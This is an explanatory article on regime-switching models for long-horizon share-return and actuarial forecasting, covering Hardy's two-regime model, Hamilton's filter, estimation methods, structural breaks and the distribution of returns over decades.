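# Regime-switching models for long-horizon financial and actuarial forecasting, and what structural breaks do to them

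## What a regime-switching model assumes, and why long forecasts use one

A regime-switching model is a statistical model in which a series, such as the monthly returns on a share index, moves between a few hidden states, or regimes. Each regime has its own average and variability, and the series switches between regimes at random. Economists use such models to describe recessions and expansions. Actuaries, who work out how much insurers and pension funds must hold to pay future claims and pensions, use them to forecast investment returns over periods of ten to fifty years.

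The accuracy of such a forecast matters most when an insurer has guaranteed the result. A typical contract invests the policyholder's premium in a share fund and guarantees that the payout at maturity, or on death, will be at least the premium. Hardy (2003), in *Investment Guarantees*, compared this guarantee with ordinary life cover. An insurer that sells 10,000 life policies to unrelated people, each with a 5% chance of a claim, expects 500 claims with a standard deviation of 22, and the chance of more than 600 is below one in 100,000. If the same insurer sells 10,000 guarantees on one share index, each also with a 5% chance of a claim, the expected number is still 500, but either all 10,000 lead to claims or none does. Selling more contracts does not diversify this risk, and adding a small margin to the 5% does not cover it. The insurer therefore needs to estimate the probability of a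 very bad outcome for the index over the whole term.

There are few direct observations of returns over decades. *A Regime-Switching Model of Long-Term Stock Returns* (Hardy, 2001), which introduced many actuaries to regimes, used monthly returns on the S&P 500 index of US shares and on the main Toronto index. The US data ran from 1956 to 1999, as Robert Stone reported in the actuarial newsletter *Risks and Rewards* (2002). Those 528 months contain only four complete ten-year periods that do not overlap, and only one such thirty-year period. Actuaries therefore model monthly returns, for which they have hundreds of observations, and combine them to forecast decades. The model's assumptions about how one month follows another affect the forecast all the way to year thirty.

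### The lognormal model and what it misses

The basic quantity is the log return, the natural logarithm of the ratio of an investment's value at the end of a period to its value at the start. A fund that goes from 100 to 102 has a log return of about 1.98%. Log returns add over time, so the log return over ten years is the sum of the 120 monthly log returns. The exponential of that sum is the accumulation factor, which is the value at the end of the ten years of one unit invested at the start. Volatility is the standard deviation of log returns, usually stated per year. If the months are independent, yearly volatility is monthly volatility times the square root of twelve.

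In the plain lognormal model, every month's log return is an independent draw from one normal distribution with a fixed mean and volatility. The accumulation factor over any horizon is therefore lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normal. Freeland, Hardy and Till (2009), in *Assessing Regime Switching Equity Return Models*, point out that this is the discrete version of the process behind the Black–Scholes formula for option prices. The model has only two parameters, which Hardy estimated for the S&P 500 data as a mean of 0.9% a month and a volatility of 14.38% a year, or about 4.15% a month. The model is also stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not depend on the date, so every ten-year period has the same distribution of outcomes.

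Actual share returns differ from the lognormal model in ways that matter to someone who has sold a guarantee. Extreme months are far more common than the model implies, a property called fat tails. The extremes tend to be losses, which gives the distribution a negative skew. Volatile months also cluster, whereas in the lognormal model each month's return is independent of the last. Freeland and colleagues put the S&P 500's log return for October 2008 at −18.4%, which is more than four and a half standard deviations below the mean of Hardy's lognormal fit. Under that fit, a month that bad or worse should occur about once in 50,000 years. Hardy had already warned that returns people once dismissed as infeasible did occur, in the early 1970s and in October 1987.

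Much of the misfit seems to come from volatility that changes over time. Park and Sarantsev (2024), in *Log Heston Model for Monthly Average VIX*, found that monthly index returns were much closer to independent normal draws after being divided by the VIX, a measure of expected volatility derived from option prices. In their model, volatility can take any value and drifts back towards an average, so the result supports changing volatility in general without singling out a small set of regimes. Freeland and colleagues observe that single-regime models often fit reasonably well over short periods but usually fail over longer ones, which include more than one kind of market.

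### The hidden Markov chain

A regime-switching model keeps the normal distribution but uses more than one of them. With two regimes it comes down to this:

yₜ = μ(sₜ) + σ(sₜ) εₜ,  where Pr(sₜ = j | sₜ₋₁ = i) = pᵢⱼ

Here yₜ is the log return in month t, and sₜ is the regime in that month, either 1 or 2. The regime determines the mean μ and the volatility σ, and εₜ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The transition probability pᵢⱼ is the chance that a month in regime i is followed by a month in regime j. The regimes form a Markov chain, which means that the probability of each regime next month depends only on the regime this month. The chain is hidden because analysts observe only the returns, from which they estimate how probable each regime is.

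Hardy's two-regime lognormal model, which actuaries call RSLN2, has this form. Stone reports Hardy's estimates for the S&P 500, and the last two rows of the table are calculated from them.

| | Calm regime | Turbulent regime |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log return per month | 1.26% | −1.85% |
| Volatility per year | 12.1% | 25.9% |
| Chance of leaving in any month | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Average length of a spell | 25 months | 2.6 months |
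| Long-run regime probability | 90.5% | 9.5% |

The long-run probability of a regime is the share of time the chain spends in it over a very long run. For the turbulent regime, it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.38).

Weighted by these shares, the two regimes give a mean monthly log return of 0.96% and an annualized volatility of 14.4%. The single lognormal fit has nearly the same mean and volatility, so the second regime mainly changes the shape of the distribution. With Hardy's values, the formulas for a mixture of two normals in Ang and Timmermann's *Regime Changes and Financial Markets* (2011) give a skew of about −0.5 and a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of about 5.3, compared with 0 and 3 for a normal distribution. With two regimes, the model implies a month like October 2008 about once in 65 years, even though its estimates use data that end in 1999.

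In these formulas, skew appears only if the two means differ, and here the turbulent regime has the lower mean as well as the higher volatility. Spells of turbulence come from the persistence of the chain, measured as the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same regime, minus one. For Hardy's model that gives 0.96 + 0.62 − 1 = 0.58, so a little over half of the present regime's effect on next month's odds remains the month after. With six parameters instead of the lognormal model's two, the regime-switching model produces all the features that the lognormal model lacks and is still simple enough to project over decades.

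### Hamilton's model of recessions

The technique came to actuaries from economics. In 1973 Stephen Goldfeld and Richard Quandt published a Markov model for switching regressions, in which a hidden chain decides which set of regression coefficients applies. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, extended the idea to autoregressions, where each value of a series depends on earlier ones. His algorithm for inferring the hidden states and estimating the parameters together made the approach practical.

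Hamilton applied the model to the growth of US real gross national product after the Second World War. Boldin's *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach* (1996) quotes the estimates for 1952 to 1984, in which output shrank by 0.36% a quarter in one regime and grew by 1.16% a quarter in the other. The probability of staying in the same regime for another quarter was 0.755 when output was shrinking and 0.905 when it was growing, which makes the average recession about four quarters long and the average expansion between ten and eleven. Hamilton gave the model no official recession dates, but its switches fell close to the turning points chosen by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private body that dates US recessions.

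He also found that a typical recession lowers the level of output permanently by about 3%. The model's two regimes differ in growth by 1.52 percentage points a quarter, and the effect of the present regime on expected growth is multiplied by 0.66 each quarter (0.755 + 0.905 − 1). The expected shortfall over all later quarters is therefore 1.52 × (0.66 + 0.66² + 0.66³ + …), or about 3%. The model has no third regime of unusually fast growth in which the economy could make up the loss, so the permanence is partly an assumption. Eo and Morley (2022), in *Why Has the U.S. Economy Stagnated Since the Great Recession?*, relaxed this assumption with a model that allows trend growth to change and recessions to have either permanent or temporary effects. They attribute the weak output after 2009 mainly to a slowdown in trend growth that began before the recession, though other economists dispute this.

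Whether a recession is a distinct state is an older argument. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, argues that it is, because different forces take over in a downturn. Demand drops across many sectors at once, and the rapid rise in unemployment sets off feedbacks of its own. On the opposing view, the economy is always subject to good and bad shocks, a recession is a run of unusually bad ones, and the line between recession and expansion is arbitrary. Hamilton objects that it is hard to say what bad shock would be the opposite of a technological advance. He also shows that fitting the two-regime model to output alone gives estimates very similar to those based on the NBER's dates. With the NBER's dates, growth in expansions averages 4.5% a year, and 95% of expansion quarters are followed by another. This is decent support for regimes in output. Share markets have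 no comparable official chronology, so the case for a turbulent regime there rests more heavily on how well the model fits.

### Recurring regimes and structural breaks

Recessions and market panics have happened many times, so we can estimate how often they come. The underlying assumption, as Ang and Timmermann describe it, is that history repeats. In a two-regime model, as long as each regime has some chance of ending, the chain will return to both again and again. Hardy's estimates imply that a thirty-year forecast will contain, on average, about 34 turbulent months out of 360. Conditions in the model change from month to month, but the same two regimes and transition probabilities apply in year one and in year forty, and over long horizons the model is as stationary as the lognormal one.

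A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a series that the fitted model does not allow for. Ang and Timmermann mention technological change, and some legislative and political changes, as likely causes because they are irreversible or unlikely to repeat. A regime that has never occurred has no frequency in past data, so the fitted model in effect gives it a probability of zero. How much a break harms a forecast depends on what changes and when.

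Hamilton objects to treating every large change as a break, because a break at a fixed date gives the forecaster no rule for predicting the next one and ignores the fact that downturns recur. Many events can be described as either a break or a regime. From 1979 to 1982, the US Federal Reserve targeted the quantity of money, and interest rates behaved quite differently from before. A model that treats those years as a regime assumes that similar conditions will return at some estimated rate, even though they came from a single policy decision.

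The difficulty is clearest in the fall in the volatility of US output in the early 1980s, later named the Great Moderation. McConnell and Perez Quiros (1998), in *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, found that the variance of quarterly growth up to 1983 was more than four times the variance from 1984 onwards. They fitted several two-state models to growth from 1953 to 1997. When only the average could switch, the states followed recessions and expansions, much as in Hamilton's paper. When the variance could switch as well, the states mostly stopped following the business cycle and instead marked a single move from high to low variance in the early 1980s. The estimated probability of staying in either state from one quarter to the next was 0.99. A structural break test on the same data found a break in the variance in the first quarter of 1984, but none in average growth or in the link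 between one quarter's growth and the next.

Both descriptions fit the past, but they imply very different futures. With a staying probability of 0.99, the calm state lasts 25 years on average, and the chance that high volatility returns within 30 years is about 70%. If 1984 was a permanent break, high volatility does not return unless something new happens. The single switch in the data was not enough to tell which description was right. The standard error of the 0.99 estimate was between 0.01 and 0.02, too large to rule out a staying probability of 1, which would mean the calm state never ends.

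Economists were late to recognize even this. In 1985 a forecaster had seen only a few calm quarters, which an ordinary expansion could have produced, while McConnell and Perez Quiros wrote after more than thirteen years of calm. Shortly before their paper, Boldin found that Hamilton's estimates were no longer even a local best fit once he extended the end of the sample from 1984 to 1986, but he did not trace this to a change in volatility. More recent work combines the two ideas. Writing after the Great Recession and the COVID-19 pandemic, Doz, Ferrara and Pionnier (2025), in *Switching Macroeconomic Growth and Volatility*, let average growth and volatility switch between regimes while the trend in output growth drifts slowly.

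Share returns pose the same problem. *A Stochastic Volatility Model with Random Level Shifts* (2023) reviews evidence that S&P 500 returns behave much like independent shocks whose variance occasionally moves to a new level and stays there until the next shift. If so, a turbulent period need not be a return to an earlier state, and Hardy's estimate that 9.5% of months are turbulent is a less reliable guide to the next forty years than it looks.

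## How hidden regimes are inferred and the parameters estimated

Hardy inferred the 9.5% share, like every other figure in the fitted model, from the returns alone, because nobody observed which of the 528 months were turbulent. Analysts could calculate the probability of each regime in each month if they knew the parameters, but estimating the parameters with simple averages requires knowing the regimes. They know neither, so the methods in use estimate the parameters and the regime probabilities together.

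Hardy estimated the six parameters of RSLN2 by maximum likelihood. The calculations below use the S&P 500 estimates from *Risks and Rewards*, with volatilities converted from yearly to monthly figures. The calm regime has a mean of 1.26% a month, a volatility of 3.49% and a 0.04 probability of switching to the turbulent regime. The turbulent regime has a mean of −1.85% a month, a volatility of 7.48% and a 0.38 probability of switching back.

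### Hamilton's filter

Hamilton's filter calculates the probability of the data one month at a time. Summing over every possible sequence of regimes would be impossible, because two regimes and 528 months give about 10¹⁵⁹ sequences. Under the Markov property, next month's regime depends only on this month's, so the current probabilities of the two regimes contain all the information from the past that a forecast needs. The same recursion is called the forward algorithm in other fields. *Non-Homogeneous Markov-Switching Generalized Additive Models for Location, Scale, and Shape* (2026) still relies on it, because its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the series.

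Hamilton sets out the filter as a loop that runs once for each observation. It begins each month by predicting the regime from last month's probabilities:

Pr(sₜ = j | past) = p₁ⱼ Pr(sₜ₋₁ = 1 | past) + p₂ⱼ Pr(sₜ₋₁ = 2 | past)

When the month's return yₜ arrives, the filter multiplies each predicted probability by the normal density of that return in the regime concerned. The sum of the two products is the density that the whole model gave to the return before it was known:

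f(yₜ | past) = Pr(sₜ = 1 | past) f₁(yₜ) + Pr(sₜ = 2 | past) f₂(yₜ)

Dividing each product by this sum completes Bayes' rule and makes the two probabilities add up to one again. The results are the filtered probabilities, which are the probabilities of each regime in the current month given the data up to and including that month. They are used to predict the next month's regime probabilities. The sum is also kept, because it is the current month's contribution to the likelihood.

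Analysts usually start the loop with the long-run regime probabilities. Suppose these give a 9.5% chance of turbulence, and the index then has a log return of −8%.

| | Calm | Turbulent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Density of a −8% return | 0.340 | 3.804 |
| Product | 0.308 | 0.362 |
| Filtered probability | 46% | 54% |
| Prediction for next month | 65% | 35% |

A fall of 8% is 2.65 standard deviations below the calm mean but only 0.82 below the turbulent one, so its density is about eleven times higher in the turbulent regime. Observing it raises the probability of turbulence from 9.5% to 54%. The predicted probability of turbulence for the following month is lower, at 0.54 × 0.62 + 0.46 × 0.04, or about 35%, because turbulent spells in this model are short. Once that month's return is known, the filtered probability rises to 86% if the return is another −8%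 and drops to 19% if it is a gain of 2%.

The filter responds to the size of a return as well as its sign. With Hardy's estimates, any return between about −3.1% and +7.3% is more likely in the calm regime, so it lowers the probability of turbulence. A return outside that range raises that probability, so even a 10% monthly gain is evidence of turbulence.

### Maximum likelihood

The likelihood of the whole series is the product of the monthly densities that the filter has kept. In practice analysts add their logarithms:

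log L = log f(y₁) + log f(y₂ | y₁) + … + log f(y₅₂₈ | y₁, …, y₅₂₇)

Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the values of the six parameters that give the largest total, running the filter again for each set tried. The calculation is small enough for a spreadsheet, and Hardy mentions an Excel workbook for it that the Society of Actuaries planned to distribute.

Under Hardy's single lognormal fit, each of the two 8% falls has a density of 0.97. Under the regime-switching model, the first has a density of only 0.67, because the calm regime was more probable at that point, and the second has a density of 1.57. An isolated fall of this size is therefore evidence against a second regime, while two in a row are slight evidence for one (the two densities multiply to 1.05 under regime switching and 0.93 under the single lognormal). Extreme months are much stronger evidence. For a return of −18.4%,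 as in October 2008, the regime-switching density is more than 200 times the lognormal one, even when the filter starts from a 9.5% probability of turbulence.

Maximum likelihood gives no special weight to the losses that matter to an insurer. Most months are ordinary, and Hardy warns that the method tends to fit the centre of the distribution and may fit the tails less well. Her book has a chapter on adjusting the estimates to match the left tail.

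The estimates for the turbulent regime also rest on little data. A 9.5% share of 528 months is about 50 months. Even if an analyst knew which months those were, the standard error of their mean would be 7.48% / √50, or about 1.1 percentage points, so the estimate of −1.85% is less than two standard errors from zero. The standard error of the 0.38 chance of leaving would be about 0.07. The true uncertainty is larger because the analyst has to infer which months were turbulent. Calculated the same way, the standard error of the calm mean is only about 0.16 points.

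### Smoothed probabilities and the EM algorithm

Filtered probabilities use only the data available at the time. Once later returns are in, they can help to classify an earlier month, and the result is a smoothed probability. Hamilton calculates it by running backwards from the end of the sample:

Pr(sₜ = i | all data) = Pr(sₜ = i | data to t) × Σⱼ pᵢⱼ Pr(sₜ₊₁ = j | all data) / Pr(sₜ₊₁ = j | data to t)

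The ratio on the right compares the updated probability of a regime in month t + 1 with the probability predicted earlier. In the worked example, the filtered probability of turbulence was 54% in the month of the first −8% return. A second −8% return raises the probability for that earlier month to 86%, while a 2% gain instead lowers it to 44%.

Smoothed probabilities are better for describing history, but they can mislead readers about how well a model would have given warning. van Norden and Schaller (1993), in *Regime Switching in Stock Market Returns*, point out that a crash in one month raises the smoothed probability of the crash regime in the month before. A chart of smoothed probabilities can therefore appear to anticipate a crash when the model had no information about it. Hamilton and Marcelle Chauvet have published US recession probabilities every quarter since 2005, without revising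 them. They wait for only one more quarter of output figures before they classify a quarter, and they estimate the parameters only from the data released by then. Hamilton reports that the results have followed the official recession dates very well.

Smoothing is also half of the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which Hamilton adapted to these models in 1990 as an alternative to a general numerical search. The algorithm starts from a guess at the parameters and uses it to calculate smoothed probabilities for every month. It then re-estimates the parameters as if those probabilities were fractions of a month spent in each regime. A month with a 54% chance of turbulence counts as 0.54 of a month in the turbulent average and 0.46 in the calm one:

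new μⱼ = Σₜ wₜⱼ yₜ / Σₜ wₜⱼ,  where wₜⱼ = Pr(sₜ = j | all data)

The new volatilities are calculated from the squared deviations, using the same weights. The new transition probability pᵢⱼ is the expected number of moves from i to j divided by the expected number of months in i from which a move was possible. The new parameters give new smoothed probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the estimates converge. The likelihood never falls from one cycle to the next, but the algorithm is only certain to reach a local maximum.

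### Local maxima and interchangeable labels

A local maximum is a set of parameters that no small change can improve, although a quite different set may fit better. These models tend to have several because the same months can be divided into regimes in more than one way. Van Norden and Schaller's results for US shares from 1929 to 1989 illustrate the two main ways. When they allowed only the mean to switch, they found a normal state and a rare crash state, in which shares lost about 17% in a month and which had only a 26% chance of lasting another month. When they allowed only the variance to switch, they found long quiet periods, with a 99% chance of continuing each month, and long volatile ones, with a 94% chance. When both can switch, a search that starts near one of these groupings may stop there even if the other fits better.

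In the study's data, the version with both switching resembled the volatile-spell grouping, and several search algorithms gave the same results. That agreement is reassuring, but the result also depends on where the search starts, so analysts usually run it from many starting values and keep the best result.

Some peaks in the likelihood are worthless. Suppose the turbulent mean equals one observed return exactly, and the turbulent volatility shrinks towards zero. The density of that return then grows without limit, while the calm regime accounts for all the others. Because the likelihood has no upper bound, researchers have to look for the best sensible peak. Estima, which makes econometrics software, ran into a version of this problem with an oil price series that had so many periods of no change that one regime could fit them perfectly. Its programmers blurred the zeros slightly to prevent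 this.

Other peaks are exact copies of each other. The likelihood stays the same if an analyst swaps the two regimes' parameters, so that regime 1 is the turbulent one and regime 2 the calm one. Every solution therefore has two equivalent versions with two regimes, and six with three. Analysts assign the names "calm" and "turbulent" afterwards, by looking at the estimates. The swap is harmless for a single best fit, but it can distort the results of methods that average over many sets of parameters, because the labels may swap partway through.

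### Bayesian sampling

Maximum likelihood produces one set of parameter estimates, while a Bayesian analysis produces a probability distribution over all the parameters. This distribution shows how uncertain the estimates are, which is useful when three of the six depend on 50 turbulent months. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes the parameter values considered plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The posterior for a regime-switching model has no convenient formula, so the analyst uses a computer to draw samples from it.

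A common method is the Gibbs sampler, which alternates between drawing the parameters and drawing the regimes. Given a regime for every month, the parameters are easy to draw. Suppose the current draw has 50 turbulent months, not counting the final month of the data, and the market leaves the turbulent regime after 20 of them. With a uniform prior, the chance of leaving has a beta distribution with parameters 21 and 31, which has a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The sampler draws a value from that distribution, and draws the means and volatilities in a similar way.

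The sampler then draws a new sequence of regimes. Hartman and Heaton (2010), in *Accounting for Regime and Parameter Uncertainty in Regime-Switching Models*, describe two ways to do this. One updates a single month at a time. The other runs Hamilton's filter forwards, draws the final month's regime from its filtered probability, and then draws the earlier months in reverse order. In the worked example, the month with a 54% chance of turbulence would be drawn as turbulent with probability 95% if the following month had just been drawn as turbulent, and 32% if it had been drawn as calm. Drawing the whole sequence takes longer per round but should need fewer rounds. Analysts discard the early rounds, which still reflect the starting values, and keep the rest as a sample from the posterior.

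*Regime-Switching Portfolio Replication* (Till, Hardy and Freeland, 2009) compares maximum likelihood estimates with posterior averages for the S&P 500, using a different fit from Hardy's original one. The means and volatilities are almost the same, but the transition probabilities differ. The monthly chance of entering turbulence is 4.8% by maximum likelihood and 6.2% as a posterior average, and the monthly chance of leaving it is 20% and 26% respectively. One likely reason is that a small probability can be well above its best estimate but cannot go below zero, which pulls the average up. Under both pairs, the market is turbulent about 19% of the time, but the posterior averages imply shorter and more frequent spells.

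They also simulated the cost of hedging a ten-year put option, which pays out if the index ends below its starting level. Drawing the parameters from the posterior, instead of fixing them at the maximum likelihood values, raised the expected cost by 3% to 8%, depending on the hedging method. Hartman and Heaton likewise found that parameter uncertainty had a large effect on option prices in simulated data, much larger than the effect of uncertainty about the number of regimes.

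Hartman and Heaton also show how much trouble interchangeable labels can cause. In a three-regime fit to S&P 500 returns from 1956 to 2010, two regimes had nearly identical means, 1.14% and 1.16% a month, but different volatilities, 4.1% and 2.4%. When they numbered the regimes in order of their means, these two repeatedly swapped labels between draws, so the distribution of each volatility had two peaks. Ordering the regimes in the same draws by volatility removed the second peak.

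### Variants of the model

Most alternatives to RSLN2 keep the hidden chain and the filter but change how returns behave within a regime or what drives the switches.

Hamilton's own recession model has autoregressive means. With one lag it is

yₜ = μ(sₜ) + φ (yₜ₋₁ − μ(sₜ₋₁)) + εₜ

so part of last period's deviation from its regime's mean carries over into this period. The manual of the statistics program Stata recommends this form for series that adjust gradually after a switch, and a model without the carry-over for series that adjust at once. The density now depends on last period's regime as well as this one's. Hamilton deals with this by treating each pair of regimes as a single state, which gives four states for one lag and 32 for the four lags in his 1989 paper. Share returns seem to have little need of it. Van Norden and Schaller tested their fitted models for leftover correlation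 between one month and the next and found none.

A different extension allows volatility to move within each regime. In the widely used GARCH model, this period's variance depends on the last period's variance and on the size of its surprise:

σₜ² = ω + α εₜ₋₁² + β σₜ₋₁²

Combining this with regimes breaks the shortcut the filter depends on. Each month's variance depends on that month's regime and the previous month's variance, and therefore on every regime since the start of the data. With two regimes, there are 1,024 possible variances after ten months, one for each path. Gray (1996), in *Modeling the conditional distribution of interest rates as a regime-switching process*, got round this by averaging the variances across regimes after each step and carrying forward only the average. He designed the model for short-term interest rates, but Freeland and colleagues use a ten-parameter version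 for shares.

Opinions of Gray's shortcut differ. In *Gray JFE 1996 Markov Switching GARCH model*, a post accompanying his replication of the paper, Tom Doan judged the averaging too imprecise to work well and the model extremely difficult to fit. Adoho (2019) used the EM algorithm to estimate the version that keeps the full history, and recovered the true parameters satisfactorily from 100 simulated series. A more common solution, proposed by Haas and colleagues in 2004, is to run a separate GARCH process for each regime all the time, with the hidden chain determining which one applies. This makes the likelihood exact, but volatility does not carry over from one regime to the next.

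*Multi-Scale Markov-Switching GARCH* (Chaudhary, 2026) applied this approach to the euro–dollar exchange rate, with three regimes. An ordinary GARCH model of the same rate gave an α of 0.30, compared with the usual 0.05 to 0.10 for currencies. Chaudhary attributes this to the single regime, which means the model has to respond too strongly to each shock in order to track changes of regime. Adding regimes improved the volatility forecasts only slightly, raising the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes from 0.526 to 0.537. The case for adding GARCH is weaker still for monthly share returns, where Van Norden and Schaller found no sign of remaining GARCH-type effects once they had allowed for two regimes.

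The variant with the largest consequences for long forecasts is probably the drawdown model that the actuary Christian-Marc Panneton proposed in 2002. It keeps track of how far the index is below its previous peak:

Dₜ = min(0, Dₜ₋₁ + yₜ)

The mean return in each regime is then a constant plus φDₜ₋₁, where φ may differ between regimes, so the model has eight parameters. If φ is negative, losses raise the expected return until the index has recovered. With φ at −0.05, a fall of 20% in log terms would add one percentage point to the next month's mean. This effect makes very poor results over ten or twenty years less likely, so guarantees look cheaper. According to Investment Executive, Canada's financial regulator refused to consider models with this kind of recovery when insurers used their own models to set capital for investment guarantees.

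The transition probabilities can also vary, depending on something observed the month before. This changes only the prediction step of the filter. Van Norden and Schaller used the ratio of share prices to dividends. In their estimates, the chance that a bad state would continue ranged from nearly 100% in the depths of the Great Depression to about 50% in the early 1970s. The chance of entering the bad state rose before seven of the ten largest crashes in their data. However, those estimates used the whole sample, including the crashes, and the ratio's effects on the two probabilities were not statistically significant at the 5% level. A thirty-year forecast would also need a model of the price–dividend ratio.

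Chaudhary made the transition probabilities depend on an index of market stress and judged the result by the Akaike information criterion, which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log likelihood, so lower is better. The change improved the score by 691 points on four-hourly data and 500 on hourly data, but worsened it by 2,170 on daily data. Chaudhary attributes the daily result to having too many parameters for 1,871 days. However, the larger model includes the fixed-probability model as a special case and has only nine more parameters, so at its true maximum likelihood it could score at most 18 points worse. The search for that maximum more likely ended at a poor local maximum.

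### Residuals when the regime is unseen

Analysts usually check a fitted model by looking at its residuals. In a model with one regime, each month's residual is the return minus the mean, divided by the volatility. If the model is right, the residuals are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and too many large ones indicate that the model's tails are too thin. In RSLN2 every month has two possible residuals, one for each regime, because the regime is not observed. For the −8% month, the residual is −2.65 if the market was calm and −0.82 if it was turbulent.

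Freeland and colleagues explain why the simple solutions fail. Averaging the two residuals, weighted by the filtered probabilities of their regimes, gives −1.66 for this month. Such averages are generally too small in magnitude, and when a return lies between the two means, the residuals have opposite signs and largely cancel. Hardy, Freeland and Till (2006), in *Validation of Long-Term Equity Return Models for Equity-Linked Guarantees*, had suggested taking the residual of the more probable regime, which is −0.82 here. That is usually the right one, but when it is wrong, the true residual is likely to be much larger in magnitude, as −2.65 would be here. Both methods produce residuals with thinner tails than the true ones, which is a serious fault in a test of whether the model allows for extreme losses.

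Their later solution is to choose the regime at random, using the filtered probabilities. For the −8% month, the residual is then −0.82 with a 54% chance and −2.65 with a 46% chance. If the model is correct, the resulting residuals are exactly independent and standard normal, even though some will be computed from the wrong regime. This is because, given the earlier data, a regime drawn this way has the same joint distribution with the return as the true regime has.

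A new set of random numbers gives a new set of residuals, so Freeland and colleagues generate many sets and combine them. They sort each set from smallest to largest, then average all the smallest values, all the second smallest, and so on, because averaging month by month would bring back the weighted residuals. They plot these averages against the values expected from a normal distribution. To check the tails more closely, they calculate the Jarque–Bera statistic, which combines skew and excess kurtosis, for 1,000 sets of residuals at a time.

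They applied these checks to RSLN2, the drawdown model, the regime-switching GARCH model and a mixture model in which each month's regime is independent of the last. All four looked close to normal on the first plot, with the GARCH model furthest from the line. On the Jarque–Bera plot, RSLN2 came closest to what a normal distribution would give. This supports Hardy's choice of model only informally, because the 1,000 sets of residuals all come from the same series of returns and so are not independent tests.

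A good fit also leaves much about the long run uncertain. Hardy and colleagues showed in 2006 that two models with very similar likelihoods and residuals can lead to very different capital requirements for the same guarantee.

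## From monthly regimes to returns over decades

Whether a ten-year guarantee leads to a claim depends on the sum of 120 monthly log returns. To forecast that sum, an actuary needs to know how likely turbulence is in each future month and how many turbulent months the term is likely to contain. Both follow from the transition probabilities. The figures in this section use Hardy's estimates for the S&P 500 and ignore insurers' charges.

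### Forecasting the regime

Let xₕ be the probability that the market is turbulent h months from now. It will be turbulent a month later if it switches from calm or stays turbulent:

xₕ₊₁ = p₁₂ (1 − xₕ) + (1 − p₂₁) xₕ = p₁₂ + λxₕ,  where λ = 1 − p₁₂ − p₂₁

The number λ is the persistence of the chain, 0.58 for Hardy's model. One value of x stays the same from month to month, and that is the long-run regime probability π₂ = p₁₂ / (p₁₂ + p₂₁), here 9.5%. Subtracting π₂ from both sides shows that the gap between the forecast and the long-run probability shrinks by the factor λ every month, so

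xₕ = π₂ + λʰ (x₀ − π₂)

| Months ahead | Chance of turbulence if calm now | If turbulent now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 62% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 40% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 27% |
| 6 | 9.2% | 13% |
| 12 | 9.5% | 9.7% |

The influence of the present regime halves about every 1.3 months (ln 0.5 / ln 0.58), so it has almost disappeared after a year.

Its effect on the cumulative return is therefore limited, however long the horizon. A market that is turbulent today will have, on average, λ + λ² + λ³ + … = λ / (1 − λ), or 1.38, more turbulent months in the future than one that is calm today. Each of these months lowers the expected log return by 3.11 percentage points, the difference between the two regimes' means, for a total of 4.3 points. By comparison, the standard deviation of the log return is about 15 points over one year, 48 over ten and 84 over thirty. In practice analysts have only a filtered probability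 of turbulence, and the 54% that followed the 8% fall in the earlier example lowers the expected return over any long period by only 1.9 points.

The long-run probabilities matter far more, because they apply to every month of the forecast. One extra percentage point of time in turbulence lowers the expected thirty-year log return by 360 × 0.01 × 3.11, or 11.2 points, more than twice the effect of knowing today's regime with certainty. If the monthly chance of entering turbulence were 0.05 instead of 0.04, the turbulent share would rise from 9.5% to 11.6%, and the median value of one unit after thirty years would fall from about 32 to about 25. A chance of 0.05 is hard to rule out from the data, because the estimate of 0.04 rests on about 19 moves into turbulence and would have a standard error of about 0.009 even if the regimes were known.

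All this depends on λ being well below one. McConnell and Perez Quiros's staying probabilities of 0.99 for the volatility of US output give a λ of 0.98 and a half-life of 34 quarters. When regimes change this slowly, the current state affects a forecast for decades.

### Counting the turbulent months

Over 120 months, two regimes can occur in about 10³⁶ different orders. The order does not affect the final value, because log returns are summed, so the actuary only needs the number of turbulent months, which has 121 possible values. Hardy used this to derive the exact distribution function of the accumulation factor.

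Let qᵢ(n, r) be the probability that exactly r of the next n months are turbulent, given that the market is in regime i now. Next month is either calm, which leaves r turbulent months to come in the remaining n − 1, or turbulent, which leaves r − 1:

qᵢ(n, r) = pᵢ₁ q₁(n − 1, r) + pᵢ₂ q₂(n − 1, r − 1)

The recursion starts from qᵢ(0, 0) = 1, since zero months contain zero turbulent ones, and builds up one month at a time. At the end, the actuary weights q₁ and q₂ by the probabilities of the two regimes today. If the weights are the long-run probabilities, the next two months have an 86.9% chance of containing no turbulent month, a 7.2% chance of containing one and a 5.9% chance of containing two. These figures would be 81.9%, 17.2% and 0.9% if each month's regime were independent of the last, so persistence makes both extremes more likely.

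Given r turbulent months out of n, the cumulative log return is a sum of independent normal draws and so is itself normal, with

mean mᵣ = (n − r) μ₁ + r μ₂ and variance vᵣ² = (n − r) σ₁² + r σ₂²

The distribution of the cumulative log return S is a mixture of these normals, one for each possible r:

Pr(S ≤ x) = Σᵣ Pr(r turbulent months) × Φ((x − mᵣ) / vᵣ)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting x = 0 gives the chance that the investment ends below its starting value.

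| Turbulent months in ten years | Mean log return | Standard deviation | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 151% | 38% | 0.004% |
| 11 | 117% | 44% | 0.4% |
| 24 | 77% | 50% | 6.3% |

A decade has an average of 11.4 turbulent months, with a standard deviation of 6.2, so a decade with 24 is about two standard deviations above the average. Over all 121 possible counts of turbulent months, the chance of a loss after ten years is about 1.2%. Most of that chance comes from decades with unusually many turbulent months.

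### The long-run variance

The variance of the cumulative return has a simpler formula. Timmermann (1999), in *Moments of Markov Switching Models*, derived the variance and autocovariances of models of this type. For two regimes, the covariance between the returns of two months that are s months apart is

π₁π₂ (μ₁ − μ₂)² λˢ

as Chan, Zhang and Cheung, in *Temporal Aggregation of Equity Return Time-Series Models*, show by combining Timmermann's result with the multi-step transition probabilities. Two months' returns are correlated because they are likely to share a regime, and therefore a mean. The correlation fades at the same rate as the regime forecast.

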